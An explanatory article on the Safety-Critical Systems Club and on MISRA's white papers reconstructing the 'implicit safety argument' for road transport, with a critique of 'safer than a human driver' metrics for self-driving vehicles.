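The Club brings together engineers, academics and regulators who work on systems that lives depend on, such as railway signalling, air traffic control and medical equipment. It first met in July 1991, with sponsorship from two UK public bodies, according to SCSC's *About the Safety-Critical Systems Club*. It has held a symposium every year since 1993. It also runs seminars and working groups and publishes a newsletter and a peer-reviewed journal.

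Rivett chaired the Club's Steering Group from 2019 to 2024, according to the February issue of its newsletter, SCSC's *Safety Systems* (2025). The Club became a community interest company, which exists to benefit a community rather than shareholders, in December 2020, during his term. Nothing shows what part he played in that change. The Club thanked him for his service with a book about Jaguar cars at the symposium dinner in February 2025, according to SCSC's May 2025 newsletter. He was still a member of the Steering Group at the time.

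He has written at least three pieces for the Club. He and Donna Champion wrote *The Strategic Implications of ISO 26262*, dated January 2014. SCSC's list of papers has no summary of it, but the title suggests that they discussed what the standard meant for a company's strategy as well as for its engineers. In 2022 he and four other Club members wrote the newsletter article on careers in safety. The third piece is the 2025 symposium paper on self-driving vehicles, which draws on several years of work at York and in MISRA.

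### An argument that nobody wrote down

Rivett did some of the groundwork alone in his 2022 report *Public Road Transport System and Vehicle Models*, written as a fellow of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Publications* page, the report is meant to help people identify all the risks that self-driving vehicles bring. It covers the road network, the people and vehicles that use it, the weather, and how these affect one another.

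The 2019 guidelines from MISRA's Safety Case working group covered only the safety argument that ISO 26262 requires. The group then turned to vehicles that drive themselves without a person ready to take over. In April 2024 MISRA published the first of a series of white papers on these vehicles, by Birch, Blackburn, Monkhouse, Ratiu and Rivett. Monkhouse, Rivett and Blackburn introduced the first two white papers to the Club in their 2025 paper.

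Monkhouse and colleagues begin by observing that nobody has ever produced a safety case for road transport as a whole, yet people build cars, design junctions and license drivers as though it were acceptably safe. They call the unwritten reasoning behind this the implicit safety argument. The 2024 white paper reconstructs that argument by treating personal transport as a public service, comparable to a railway or a hospital.

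The argument begins with one broad claim, that everyone concerned has taken all appropriate measures to stop the service from harming people. The claim has limits. It covers the intended users on the intended roads, using the vehicle as intended or misusing it in ways that somebody could reasonably foresee. It then divides into three narrower claims:

| Part of the service | What somebody has to show | Typical measures |
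|---|---|---|
| Driver and passengers | Nothing they do, or fail to do, will make the vehicle cause harm | Driver training, driving tests, traffic law |
| Roads and supporting services | They will not undermine the vehicle's ability to avoid harm | Road maintenance, signs, traffic lights, school crossing patrols |
| Vehicle | It will not cause harm | Vehicle regulations, standards such as ISO 26262 |

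The service can still be unsafe even if all three claims are true. One organisation may have relied on something that another does not do, or the parts may behave unexpectedly when combined. MISRA points out that no organisation is responsible for checking this, and that nobody knows how far the assumptions hold in practice.

The model treats pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of other vehicles as part of the surroundings. The broad claim covers harm to them, but none of the three narrower claims covers their behaviour, even though drivers constantly rely on it. The model includes traffic law as a set of rules that govern everyone, but no claim covers its enforcement.

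A second model covers the vehicle's life from development to scrapping, because the people at risk change along the way. Members of the public may encounter a prototype on an open road, and workers who dismantle an old car must handle lithium-ion batteries and the explosive charges in airbags. The white paper also warns that a company can build an unsafe vehicle from safe parts. A safety argument for each component, however good, therefore cannot replace one for the whole vehicle.

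### When nobody is driving

MISRA notes that people in a vehicle with manual controls have more scope both to cause an accident and to prevent one. Without those controls, passengers can still do harm by choosing an unsuitable destination or opening a door at the wrong moment, but they can do little to prevent an accident.

Engineers have relied on drivers to keep control when something fails, and ISO 26262 reflects this by giving a lower ASIL to a steering fault that most drivers could control. A car that nobody on board can steer doesn't get that reduction, even if its steering is no more likely to fail.

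Other assumptions are harder to spot because they involve no fault in the car. Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights at a busy junction. With human drivers, the implicit argument is roughly that the highway authority maintains and repairs the lights, and expects drivers to notice when they are out, slow down and take turns. Under the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, drivers should treat the junction as unmarked. The car maker supplies good brakes and a clear view, and leaves the rest to the driver. Both organisations assume that someone in each car will understand what a dark traffic light means, and neither has had much reason to write that down.

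In a driverless car the assumption is false, so the vehicle's designers have to deal with the problem. ISO 26262 helps little because nothing in the car has malfunctioned. The safety case has to show that the car can distinguish a junction where the signal is dark from one that never had a signal, and that it can then cross or stop safely. It also has to allow for human drivers who expect a wave or eye contact before they move.

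If the plan is for the car to stop and contact a remote operator, the safety case has to cover whether the mobile network will keep working during a power cut. It must also cover what happens if dozens of identical cars stop at once and block an ambulance, or if an impatient passenger steps out into traffic.

Restricting the car to junctions with working lights would not be enough to avoid this, because the lights may go out when the car is thirty metres away. Engineers call such a set of limits the operational design domain, and the safety case still has to explain how the car copes outside it.

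The location also affects how much evidence a manufacturer needs. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) recommends that a significant proportion of full-system testing take place on the actual route. Under its recommendations, a company could not test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then get approval for a route in Milton Keynes, because roads vary too much. A human driver who passes a test in Coventry may drive in Milton Keynes the same afternoon. The implicit argument for allowing this is that people can adapt to unfamiliar roads, but a manufacturer cannot assume that a computer can.

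MISRA suggests that each organisation should record its important assumptions about the others, so that a car maker, for instance, could see what road designers expect of its vehicles. The five writers call this "an improbable aspiration" because car companies compete and guard their intellectual property. They also doubt that organisations would think formal agreements with each other worth the effort.

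### Is "safer than a human driver" enough?

The self-driving industry usually offers a simpler test, which is whether its vehicles will cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers do. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, criticised that test in the Club's journal in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). Their critique is separate from MISRA's work.

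Their first objection is that a fair comparison is hard. A new self-driving car on empty city streets in good weather should do better than the average human driver, whose record includes older cars, snow and some drunk driving. Road type alone can outweigh this difference. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road was about five times that on the safest.

Deaths are also too rare to show early on whether self-driving vehicles are as safe as human drivers. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles, at a time when robotaxi companies were each claiming one to three million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.04 deaths in three million miles. They would probably have none, so a company with no deaths over that distance would have almost no evidence that its vehicles were as safe.

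Even a real improvement in overall safety can hide an unacceptable problem. In one of their hypothetical examples, self-driving cars halve the number of road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, the computer makes driving more dangerous, but nobody notices because the self-driving cars also have automatic emergency braking, which most of the older cars in the comparison lack.

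The implicit safety argument helps a company look for weaknesses before its cars go into service. The MISRA models identify places to look, whereas a death rate mostly measures how the cars have already performed. A fleet could outperform human drivers for years and still fail badly in its first large power cut, because every car runs the same software and would make the same mistake. Someone who went through the three claims and asked what each organisation expected of the driver would have a reasonable chance of finding that weakness in advance.

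The case for the method still rests on reasoning, with little evidence behind it. The white paper does not apply the models to a real vehicle or trace an accident to a false assumption between organisations. El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) offer some outside support in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*. They say that deploying certified and safety-assessed vehicles is not enough to make roads safer, and find that the problem of keeping assumptions valid as technology, behaviour and policy change "remains insufficiently addressed".

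Government policy makes the problem more pressing. The UK government's *Road Safety Strategy* rejects the idea that drivers alone are responsible for safety, and expects road design, vehicles, education and law to compensate when one of them falls short. That works only if the people in charge of each know what the others rely on, and according to MISRA, nobody is responsible for finding this out.

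The models also do not specify how much risk is acceptable. MISRA deliberately left risk out of the white paper because it considered the concept necessary only when engineers apply product standards such as ISO 26262. The broad claim refers to "all appropriate measures", which mostly means complying with suitable laws, standards and working practices. This works tolerably well for ordinary cars, whose rules have had decades to mature, but the rules for self-driving cars are still developing. Two companies could disagree about which measures are appropriate for a self-driving car, and the models would not show which company was right. The models are more useful for finding missing safeguards than for deciding whether a vehicle is ready for the road.

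Koopman and Widen, who also offer no single threshold, want a vehicle to pass several tests at once, including lower risk than human drivers in comparable conditions, no shift of risk onto vulnerable people and no driving that would count as negligent in a person. They cite research in which people would tolerate self-driving cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept the risk only if the cars were about a hundred times as safe.

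In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, with the aim that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Work on the statement was under way in March 2026, when the government published the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Ordinary accident statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so they do not directly measure how safe a careful and competent driver is.
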